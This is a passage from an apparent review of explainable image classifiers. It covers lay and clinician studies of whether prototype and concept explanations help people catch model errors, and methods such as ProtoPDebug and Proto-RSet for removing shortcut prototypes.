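People who saw matched patches rejected 12 percentage points more of the errors than people who saw no explanation. The overall difference was statistically significant, but each row comes from a different classifier, so the groups judged different photographs and predictions. A stronger comparison is with people who saw the same photographs as the CHM-Corr group but without the boxes. They judged 65.7% of predictions correctly, so the boxes added 4 points. Similar photographs alone made people more trusting, probably because a classifier that looks for similar photographs finds them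 even when its prediction is wrong.

The benefit depends on how often the model errs. If it were right 90% of the time and these rates held, people shown matched patches would reject about 12 more errors per 1,000 predictions than people shown no explanation, but also about 35 more right answers. They would judge 83% of the predictions correctly, compared with 85% without an explanation. The matched patches would be worthwhile only if missing an error did at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, which may well be true in medicine.

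Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also estimated the accuracy of a team in which the software accepts the model's most confident predictions and people decide the rest. On birds, this raised CHM-Corr's accuracy from 85.5% to 86.3%, still below the 87.4% that the ordinary network scored alone.

The advantage disappeared on ImageNet, whose classes are mostly familiar animals and objects. People who saw no explanations judged 81.6% of the ImageNet predictions correctly, more than any group that saw explanations. CHM-Corr users judged 77.2% correctly.

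All the photographs in these explanations supported the model's answer. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead showed one photograph from each of the model's five most probable species. In a study with 60 people, this raised the share of bird predictions that participants judged correctly from 54.6% to 64.6%. A photograph of a Brewer's sparrow that resembles the bird being identified is less convincing beside a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow that resembles it more. The gain is larger than that from adding boxes, and the method is simple enough to use with prototype models.

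### Naming the concepts on bees and sparrows

In *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) tested a concept explanation on photographs of five species of wild bee. With help from an entomologist, they chose three concepts, such as "fuzzy orange", and used an image generator to make example pictures of each. The software explains a prediction by finding which concept's pictures are nearest to the photograph in latent space. They showed 34 people the model's suggestion with an explanation, and showed a control group of 41 only the suggestion. Each person classified ten photographs. The model got two of these wrong, and in both cases the explanation supported the wrong species.

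People with explanations agreed with 23.5% of the wrong suggestions (about 16 of 68 answers), and the control group with 29.3% (about 24 of 82). Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that their explanations enable users to identify wrong predictions, but they report no significance test, and a t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.4. People with explanations classified an average of 8.24 of the ten photographs correctly and the control group 8.05, a difference that could also easily be due to chance (p of about 0.6). The model alone classified 8 correctly. Both groups rejected most of the wrong suggestions, so the low agreement is probably due more to the task than to the explanations. The study is too small to show whether the explanations helped.

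Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with concept bottleneck models. In one part, 342 people classified ten photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows, and the model classified eight of the ten correctly. The conditions were unusually good for a concept explanation, because there were only six concepts, all six were visible in every photograph, and the researchers checked the concept labels by hand. Figures marked "about" were calculated from rounded averages and could be off by 4 or 5 points.

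| What people had | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Predicted species | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Predicted species and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| The same, with concepts they could change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

People who saw the concepts were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the predicted species. Their gain came entirely from photographs that the model classified correctly. On photographs that it misclassified, every group with a model seems to have done worse than people working alone, though none of these differences was significant. The concepts seem to have made people more willing to follow the model in general, which helps when it is right 80% of the time.

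The experiment also recorded whether people noticed wrong concepts. Those who could change concepts changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. They clearly saw some of the mistakes but left most of them alone, even with six visible concepts to check. In this group, 35% never changed anything.

Without those people, accuracy in the group rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the predicted species (p = 0.049). On photographs the model got wrong, accuracy rose from 60% to 65%. Bogani and colleagues concede that the people who remained may have been more careful, but point out that the same exclusion made no difference in the other part of their experiment, where 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent.

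The email task also provides the best evidence that concepts can help lay users catch errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw concepts such as "time pressure" classified 68% of the emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the predicted label (p = 0.047). The task was familiar, so people may have had a better idea of what a concept implied than they did with the sparrows. Someone can see that a sparrow's chest is striped and still not know which species that indicates.

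### Whether experts would do better

All of these results come from people with no expertise in the subject. Kim, Meister and colleagues write that an ideal study would use experts or the real users of an application, such as bird experts choosing between explanation methods. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) criticizes the methods themselves for often relying on users' prior knowledge of the domain.

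Knowing how classifiers work does not seem to be enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), 18 machine-learning experts used CHM-Corr's matched patches to judge whether predictions were correct. They were right 72.7% of the time, not much better than the 69.7% for lay users in the earlier bird study. Their accuracy rose only to 73.6% when they could redirect the model's attention to other parts of the image and see its new prediction.

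Knowledge of the subject could matter more. An ornithologist knows which markings separate two sparrow species, and would notice if a match relied on other features. But the ornithologist could also reject many wrong predictions just by looking at the bird, so a study of experts needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, to measure what the explanations add.

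## Whether explanations help clinicians rely on a model appropriately

Clinicians have the subject knowledge that lay users in the bird studies lacked. To find out whether explanations help them, researchers run reader studies, in which clinicians interpret images with different amounts of support from a model. Most reader studies report average accuracy, which doesn't show whether clinicians followed the model in the right cases.

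### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust from reliance in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Trust is a person's attitude that the model will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour, in which the model's output changes what the person decides. A doctor may distrust a model but still follow it because many patients are waiting.

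One measure of reliance is the weight of advice. If a clinician first estimates $a_1$, then sees the model's estimate $m$ and settles on $a_2$, it is

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{a_1 - m}.$$

Weight of advice, a measure of reliance, is 0 if the clinician ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its estimate. A high value is good only if the model's estimate is accurate enough to rely on.

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is better than one's own judgement and not following it when it is worse. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, that means accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones. A numerical estimate is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the error of the clinician's first estimate. If $y$ is the true value, reliance is appropriate when these two statements are both true or both false:

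$$|a_2 - m| < |a_1 - m| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |m - y| < |a_1 - y|.$$

The first means that the clinician moved towards the model, and the second means that the model was closer to the truth. Moving towards a worse model is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a better one is under-reliance. In these invented examples, the true length of a pregnancy is 30 weeks.

| Clinician's first estimate | Model's estimate | Clinician's second estimate | Reliance |
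|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 29 | 28 | Appropriate |
| 27 | 29 | 27 | Under-reliance |
| 29 | 26 | 28 | Over-reliance |
| 29 | 26 | 29 | Appropriate |

The measure is crude because it counts any movement towards the model, however small. A clinician who looks at the same scan again a day later may also change their estimate for reasons unrelated to the model.

Average accuracy can hide large differences in how doctors rely on a model. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 skin lesions correctly. One doctor accepts every prediction, while another rejects 10 of the 20 wrong predictions and 10 of the 80 right ones. Both doctors diagnose 80 lesions correctly, but only the second catches any of the model's mistakes.

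### Sonographers and a prototype model

Nicolson and colleagues tested a version of ProtoPNet that estimates the length of a pregnancy from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. They divided weeks 13 to 42 into 13 classes, most about two weeks wide, and let classes share prototypes because neighbouring ages look alike. They also removed weak connections, so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, compared with 42% before. A short explanation therefore showed the clinicians most of the evidence.

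Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar each judged 65 images three times, at least 24 hours apart. They worked without the model the first time, saw its estimate the second time, and saw the estimate with its matched prototypes and heatmaps the third time.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Within the model's predicted range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
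| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimates helped (p = 0.008), but none of the further changes in the last column was significant. Calculated from the ten clinicians' published changes in error, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. The study therefore can't rule out a useful benefit or a small harm.

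The average also combines opposite effects on individual clinicians. Six became more accurate with explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Clinicians who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

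Nicolson and colleagues infer that clinicians could tell whether the explanations were helping them. Clinicians who liked the explanations may instead have followed the model more, which would have improved their results whether or not they understood the basis for its estimates. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so always following it would have given a lower error than the group's average at every stage. One of the two clinicians who improved most went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%. That clinician wrote that seeing which parts of the image the model used had increased their trust, but someone who accepts 98% of estimates is rarely using the explanations to find mistakes.

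A poor explanation can lead people to stop using a good model. Another clinician lost interest in the model after seeing the explanations and stopped revealing its estimates. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. A third complained that the boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", sometimes marking the back of the skull and sometimes the front.

In the third stage, sonographers under-relied on the model, ignoring a better estimate, about twice as often as they over-relied on it. People usually fear over-reliance on automation. This result may not carry over to other tasks, because the model had an unusually large advantage here. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, and none of them had trained to do it by eye.

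Self-reported trust did not change significantly, though most answers moved slightly towards distrust. Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose a little at each stage, from 3.18 to 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. That may be because they were doing the task for the third time.

### Radiologists and wrong predictions

Few of these studies separate the cases the model got right from those it got wrong. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) does so with Proto-Caps, a model that combines concepts and prototypes to rate how malignant a lung nodule looks on a CT scan. Proto-Caps has a separate group of units for each of several attributes that radiologists use, such as roundness, sharpness of the margin and spiculation (spikes around the edge). Each attribute has its own prototypes, and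 the model predicts malignancy from the latent vectors of the closest ones. The explanation can therefore include a score for spiculation and a picture of a nodule with a similar edge.

Six radiologists, four of them with more than nine years' experience, rated 36 nodules. They saw only the model's prediction for 12 nodules, the prediction and attribute scores for another 12, and the prediction, scores and prototypes for the remaining 12. Half of the predictions in each set were wrong. A rating counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference on a five-point scale.

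The radiologists did best with both scores and prototypes when the model was right, but worst with both when it was wrong. Scores alone made little difference when the model was wrong. As the radiologists saw more of the explanation, their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise, while their confidence in right ones stayed about the same. Oversight needs explanations that make them less confident in wrong predictions. The prototypes seem to have made the model more persuasive without making its mistakes easier to see. Gallée and colleagues say earlier studies found much the same with other explanations.

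This evidence is weak, however. The paper reports box plots without significance tests, and each kind of explanation was shown with different nodules. Each set included only six wrong predictions, so one misleading nodule could change accuracy on those cases by up to 17 percentage points. The radiologists also saw only a single slice, without the patient's history or the three-dimensional scan they normally use, which may have made them easier to sway.

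If the effect is real, a test with a realistic error rate could easily miss it. Proto-Caps is about 93% accurate, so right predictions outnumber wrong ones by 13 to 1. Suppose explanations raised radiologists' accuracy by 2 points when the model was right and lowered it by 20 points when it was wrong. Average accuracy would still rise:

$$0.93 \times 2 - 0.07 \times 20 \approx 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

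A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the explanations helped, although its doctors had become much worse at catching the model's mistakes.

Afterwards, five of the six radiologists said the attribute scores rather helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Some valued the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder of the criteria. Both are benefits, but a reminder is useful only if the radiologist then checks the nodule against the criteria.

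### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) presents a concept model for telling melanoma from moles. The model detects characteristics that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma characteristics. This rule is simple enough to check by hand. The explanation lists the characteristics, outlines the image regions that most influenced their detection, and shows whether the evidence for each is strong.

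The 14 dermatologists who provided the concept labels knew each lesion's true diagnosis when they labeled it, so some labels may describe what a melanoma ought to look like rather than what the image shows. The species-level labels in CUB have a similar problem.

The reader study had 116 participants, nearly all dermatologists. Each diagnosed about 15 images in three phases: alone, with the model's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and its explanation. The phases were at least two weeks apart. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on moles.

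| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations raised trust in the model by 17.5% and the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but the change in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. Even with explanations, the average clinician was less accurate than the model alone, which scored 81%.

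The increase in overall agreement was significant (p = 0.009), but the increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not (p = 0.126). If the model was wrong on about 19% of the study images, as its test accuracy implies, agreement with correct diagnoses rose only from roughly 80% to 82%. Although the accuracy figures alone would not show it, the best estimate is therefore that explanations made clinicians more willing to accept the model's diagnoses in general, with at least as large an increase when the model was wrong.

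Displaying the model's uncertainty did not help clinicians decide when to trust it. Their trust averaged 6.95 out of 10 when the display showed strong evidence and 6.96 when it did not. Trust depended slightly on whether the reasons in the explanation matched the clinician's own, but only for melanomas. For moles, the most common reason was "melanoma simulator". One annotator had given most of the moles this label, and many participants disagreed with it.

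Clinicians and the model used the same vocabulary to explain their diagnoses but often gave different reasons. On a scale where 1 means identical lists of characteristics, the overlap averaged 0.27 between a clinician and the model, and 0.28 between two clinicians for the same lesion. Chanda and colleagues regard this as good alignment, since the model differed from clinicians about as much as they differed from each other. But when clinicians disagree this much, the model's errors are also harder to spot, because an unexpected characteristic in its explanation is weak evidence that the diagnosis is wrong.

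### A second skin study with a better result

The same group repeated the comparison with eye tracking in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), giving 76 dermatologists 16 images each, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = 0.013). That gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The 51 who took part by webcam gained 3.2 points. The 25 who wore an eye-tracking device gained 2.3 points, which was not significant, though a real effect of this size could easily fail to reach significance in a group that small.

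Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different result. The dermatologists only had to diagnose each lesion, whereas in the earlier study they had also rated their trust and confidence. They saw only the explanation the model was most confident about, which was shorter and more likely to be correct. The model's balanced accuracy was also higher, at 86.5% compared with 81% in the earlier study.

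The better model matters because agreeing with an accurate model more often raises accuracy by itself. In the cases with eye-tracking data, dermatologists agreed with the model 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. This increase could explain some of the gain in accuracy, but probably not all of it, because accuracy rose by more than agreement did. The main results do not report accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so they don't show whether dermatologists caught more of its mistakes with explanations.

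Eye movements provide a little evidence on whether explanations prompt clinicians to check a model's output. Dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the model, with or without explanations, which suggests that disagreement made them check more carefully. But when the model was wrong, the number of points didn't differ significantly with and without explanations, so explanations don't seem to have prompted extra checking when it was needed.

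The two studies may not conflict. One found a gain of 0.9 points and the other 2.8, and a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance could easily produce a difference that large (p between 0.1 and 0.2). Both results are consistent with a true gain of 1 or 2 points.

More faithful explanations also can't account for the improved accuracy. The earlier model based its diagnosis on the characteristics it detected. To train the newer model on images without concept labels, the researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics. The two outputs share a network, but the diagnosis no longer has to depend on the detected characteristics, so the model is not strictly a concept bottleneck. Its explanations may have helped dermatologists more even though they were less closely tied to its predictions.

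The effect of experience is also unsettled. In the 2024 study, the most frequent users of dermoscopy (examination with a skin magnifier) gained slightly more from explanations, while clinicians who rarely used it tended to lose accuracy. The 2025 study found no such relation, but it measured experience by years in the profession. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites another dermatology experiment, by Xu and colleagues, that agrees with the 2024 result. It reports that lay people with explanations became more likely to defer to the model, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

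### Practice and the order of the tests

The sonographers and both groups of dermatologists saw the same images in every phase, and the explanations always came last. By then the participants had more practice with the task and the model, and they may have remembered some of the images. Practice and memory could make the explanations look more helpful than they are, and boredom could make them look less helpful. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly, but that research comes from radiology and doesn't address the effect of practice.

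A study can avoid this order effect by showing explanations first to half the participants, or by using separate groups, as Bogani and colleagues did with lay people. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* used separate groups of radiologists, who looked for lesions in 50 chest x-rays. Those with explanations had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the model's output (p = 0.010). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms.

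Results are less encouraging when researchers deliberately make the model wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted about half of the false diagnoses across several kinds of visual and written explanation. Crowd workers in HIVE similarly believed more than half of the wrong bird predictions, although the tasks are too different to compare the rates closely.

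### What a review of 51 studies found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly. "Safety" means whether explanations made people less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically.

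| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations appear to help on every outcome except the one closest to error detection, which only six studies tested. In one of the two negative studies, clinicians followed the model on 86% of the cases where its output was deliberately incorrect. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy.

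The figure for diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable. Ud Din and colleagues accept comparisons with clinicians working without any model, so a study can count as positive even if only the prediction helped. One of their examples is an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024), in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. Accuracy was 82.5% without the model, 87.7% with predictions alone, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant, and 31% of the changes they prompted were wrong.

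The review concludes that example-based and concept-based explanations are more promising than heatmaps. Prototypes are examples, but most of the evidence for example-based methods comes from two other kinds of explanation: counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the image that would change the prediction, and similar past cases. Both prompt the clinician to compare alternatives, whereas a standard prototype explanation mostly displays matches that support the model's answer.

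In the strongest study of counterfactuals, by Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), counterfactuals did better than two kinds of heatmap on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the study's 118 participants were not medical experts, although the review counts them among its 861 clinicians. Both positive safety results came from small studies by teams led by Cabitza. One study, with 10 participants, presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other, with 16, presented similar cases.

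The review lists only two of its 51 studies under ProtoPNet. One is about pneumonia in children's chest x-rays. The other, Gallée and colleagues' study of lung nodules, produced the only mixed result on safety. When the review discusses safety by type of explanation, it counts that result against heatmap-like methods, although the radiologists saw attribute scores and prototypes. The result belongs with explanations based on examples and concepts, where it weakens the case that they protect clinicians from a model's mistakes.

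The review does not include the study by Nicolson and colleagues or either of the melanoma studies. These three would have added a null result for prototypes, a null result for concepts and one small gain. The 2024 melanoma study had more clinicians than any study in the review.

In a larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues excluded the study from their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. That limits what it shows about real models, but hand-made explanations should, if anything, be easier to read than a network's own.

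### Small samples and few real clinics

The median study in the review had 10 clinicians, and about 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias, partly because the review rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high-risk. That rule is reasonable, because Nicolson and colleagues' ten participants reacted so differently that replacing two or three of them could have reversed the average effect. The result of Furby and colleagues' skin study, which had 12 clinicians, is uncertain for the same reason.

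Measuring how well clinicians detect a model's errors takes even larger samples than measuring their average accuracy, because only the cases the model gets wrong provide data. A dermatologist who judges 16 images with a model that is right about 86.5% of the time sees about two wrong predictions. Researchers can include more mistakes, as Gallée and colleagues did, but doctors may behave differently with a model that is wrong half the time.

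These tests also differ from ordinary clinics in ways that affect attention. Half of the lesions in both melanoma studies were melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are plainly benign. The doctors in the studies had no patient history and no responsibility for a real patient.

Four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and none of the four used prototypes. In Carlile and colleagues (2020), 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps for suspected COVID-19 pneumonia and did not change their diagnoses. In another study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals received concept explanations of fetal ultrasound scans and rated the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases, but these ratings don't measure whether the clinicians caught any errors.

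Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time. After months of use, doctors might learn which explanations accompany the model's mistakes, or they might stop reading the explanations.

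## Correcting the model itself through its prototypes or concepts

Correcting a concept fixes one prediction, but the model will repeat the mistake on similar images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such a correction a local edit and contrast it with a global edit, which changes how the model treats every later image. A global edit can fix more mistakes for the same effort, but a bad one also affects images nobody has looked at.

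### Shortcuts

Most research on global edits is about removing shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature, such as a background or a printed mark, that appears with a class in the training images but has no real connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a network that uses a hospital's tag to detect arthritis in knee x-rays. Such a network does well on images from the same source but fails on images from other sources.

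If developers suspect that a network relies on a shortcut, such as a mark that appears in images of one class, they can test for it without using the model's explanations. Adebayo and colleagues add the mark to images of other classes and count how often the network switches to the class associated with the mark. They treat the network as relying on the shortcut if it switches more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switches less than 10%.

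In a prototype model, a shortcut can appear as a prototype. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes a network whose training photographs of crested auklets all contain a blue square. The network learns the square as one of its auklet prototypes, so it misses auklets without a square and mistakes an albatross with one for an auklet. A person who inspects the prototypes can mark the square as something to forget, and further training then moves the prototype to part of the bird.

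In a concept model, a shortcut can appear as a weight. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a model on keyboard pictures that all included a cat. If "cat" has a large weight for the class "keyboard", a user can set that weight to zero.

### Marking prototypes to forget

Bontempelli and colleagues call their method ProtoPDebug. It works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the software finds the training images that match it most strongly, usually five.
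2. A person looks at the highlighted region in each image and may mark it as a shortcut or as a good feature.
3. The software cuts out the marked regions, computes their latent vectors, and stores them in a set to forget, $F_k$, or a set to keep, $V_k$, for each class $k$. A mark that is irrelevant to every class can go into all the sets to forget.
4. The network trains further with two extra loss terms, and a new round begins. The process ends when nobody finds another shortcut.

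With $P_k$ for the prototypes of class $k$ and $K$ for the number of classes, the extra terms are

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max_{p \in P_k,\ q \in F_k} \text{sim}(p, q), \qquad \ell_{\text{keep}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \min_{p \in P_k,\ q \in V_k} \text{sim}(p, q).$$

The first term is large if any prototype of a class resembles a forbidden patch. It still applies during later training, so the network cannot simply relearn the same shortcut with another prototype. The second term discourages the network from losing good prototypes while it unlearns bad ones.

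The first experiment used five bird species and added coloured squares to the training photographs of three. The researchers gave ProtoPDebug one marked example of each square in advance, so nobody had to find the squares. On photographs without squares, the corrected network did as well as one that had never seen them. An older method, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes for matching pixels outside a region that a person has outlined. It did worse even with outlines for every training image, because each outline applies only to its own image, whereas an instruction to forget the blue square applies to all of them. However, ProtoPDebug occasionally switched to using the water behind the birds, a shortcut that nobody had marked.

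A revised version of the ProtoPDebug paper reports a second experiment, this time with real people. It used five species that the network tended to recognise by their backgrounds. In each round, ten new lay participants said whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background, and the software treated a patch as a shortcut if 80% of them chose background. Participants took about six seconds per image and agreed with one another 96% of the time. They judged every patch themselves, but the question had already specified what kind of fault to look for.

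The average F1 score, which combines missed birds and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. The share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90. Most of the forbidden backgrounds, such as branches and sky, did not return. For one species, however, the model picked up a new shortcut, the sea, after the first correction, so the participants had to notice and correct that in another round.

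Bontempelli and colleagues also corrected a network that detects COVID-19 in chest x-rays. This time members of the laboratory gave the feedback, knowing from earlier research that networks trained on these data rely on shortcuts. The F1 score on x-rays from other sources rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still a poor result. If the score refers to the COVID cases, a program that called every test x-ray positive would have scored about 0.51.

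Some prototypes need to be split rather than deleted, because they mix features that a person would separate. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues let users split such a prototype to fit their own understanding, and report more consistent prototypes with no loss of accuracy.

### Learning what people dislike

Reviewing every prototype by hand takes time. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) collected a small number of ratings and trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rest.

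Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk rated how well a prototype's highlighted region fitted the bird in a CUB photograph. The rubric gave 5 points if more than 80% of the region lay on the bird and 1 point if none did, and raters could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the body part was. Six workers rated each of 700 pairs of prototype and image. Li and colleagues trained the reward model on comparisons between 500 of these pairs. The model picked the higher-rated pair in 90.1% of comparisons from the other 200. They left out comparisons in which the ratings differed by less than half a point, so this result is little evidence of how accurately the model ranks pairs with closer ratings.

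The reward model then guides three changes to a finished ProtoPNet. The first moves each low-scoring prototype $p_j$ to increase

$$\sum_i \frac{r(x_i, p_j)}{\lambda\,\|z_i - p_j\|^2 + 1},$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward of the prototype on training image $x_i$, $z_i$ is the closest patch in that image, and $\lambda$ is a constant. Closeness to a patch counts for more where the reward is high, so the prototype drifts towards patches that people would like. This cannot rescue a prototype that matches sky in every image, because all its closest patches are sky. The second change therefore replaces very low-scoring prototypes with randomly chosen training patches that score well. The third retrains the whole network with its original loss.

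In a ProtoPNet built on VGG-19, a convolutional network, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 50.4% after the first two changes, because the rest of the network was still tuned to the old prototypes. After retraining, it reached 79.6%. Final accuracy was 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points higher than before the changes in five of the six networks and 0.3 points lower in the sixth, though the additional training may account for some of the gains.

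On average, the backgrounds did not return after retraining with the original loss, even though nothing in that loss penalizes them. The share of activation on the bird rose from 73.2% to 86.1% with the first two changes and was 86.8% after retraining, although in one network retraining lowered it by about one point.

The rubric defined a bad prototype as one that lies off the bird. Raters were therefore not looking for shortcuts as such, and the method will not catch a shortcut on the bird itself, such as a leg ring. Li and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate prototypes remained, and that features people find confusing, such as texture or contrast, may be sound. Raters may also give a good prototype a low score because its highlighting is misplaced, a problem Xu-Darme and colleagues found.

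### Choosing another model from a Rashomon set

Rudin's argument relies on there being many nearly equally accurate models, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) use such a set to avoid retraining when a user rejects a prototype. Their software, Proto-RSet, instead finds an equally good model that does not use that prototype.

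The set of all good ProtoPNets is too large to compute, so Donnelly and colleagues keep the convolutional layers and the prototypes fixed and vary only the last layer. They also let each prototype count only towards its own class. A model is then a list $w$ of one weight per prototype. If $w^*$ is the list with the lowest training loss $\ell(w^*)$, the loss near it is roughly a bowl, and the good models are those with

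$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*) \ \leq\ \theta - \ell(w^*).$$

The matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights change together, and $\theta$ is the highest loss the developer will accept, usually 10% above the lowest. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid. To remove prototype $j$, the software looks for points in the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$. If there are none, every model with an acceptable loss uses the prototype, and the software reports this to the user.

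Suppose two prototypes of the same species usually match the same images. With invented numbers, let each have weight 1, let $H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, and let the loss rise by at most 0.2. Setting only the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5, which is over the limit. Also raising the second weight to 1.9 reduces the rise to 0.095, so the first prototype can be removed. Removing both would raise the loss by 1.9. In a real network, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked quite different.

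This compensation preserves accuracy, but it can preserve a shortcut too. If both prototypes match an orange square and the user notices only one, the square keeps nearly all its influence through the other. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues faced a similar problem when shortening concept explanations. Removing either of two duplicate concepts changes nothing, but removing both does, so their software removes one concept at a time and checks again after each removal.

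To test the method, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 CUB species. They recruited lay people online and told them to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The researchers counted 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes as clear cases. Participants spent 33.6 minutes on average, of which only 2.1 minutes were computation. The table compares Proto-RSet with other ways of removing the prototypes participants chose.

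| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 min | −0.5 points |
| Set weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 points |
| Set weights to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 min | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 min | +0.8 points |

ProtoPDebug's results varied much more than Proto-RSet's, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points compared with 0.7. Retraining the last layer was about as accurate as Proto-RSet, but it only penalises the removed prototypes, so some of them regain weight. Proto-RSet's main advantages are speed and a guarantee that a removed prototype stays out.

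The participants seem more skilled than typical users. Of 51 people, Donnelly and colleagues excluded 20 who had found two or fewer of the 27 clear cases or had removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. Only four earned the bonus for correcting every error within 30 minutes. The remaining 31 people removed an average of 81 prototypes, at least 54 of which were not among the clear cases. Some were probably good bird features, because the exclusion rule did not penalise removing a bird's wing if the photograph also contained a square.

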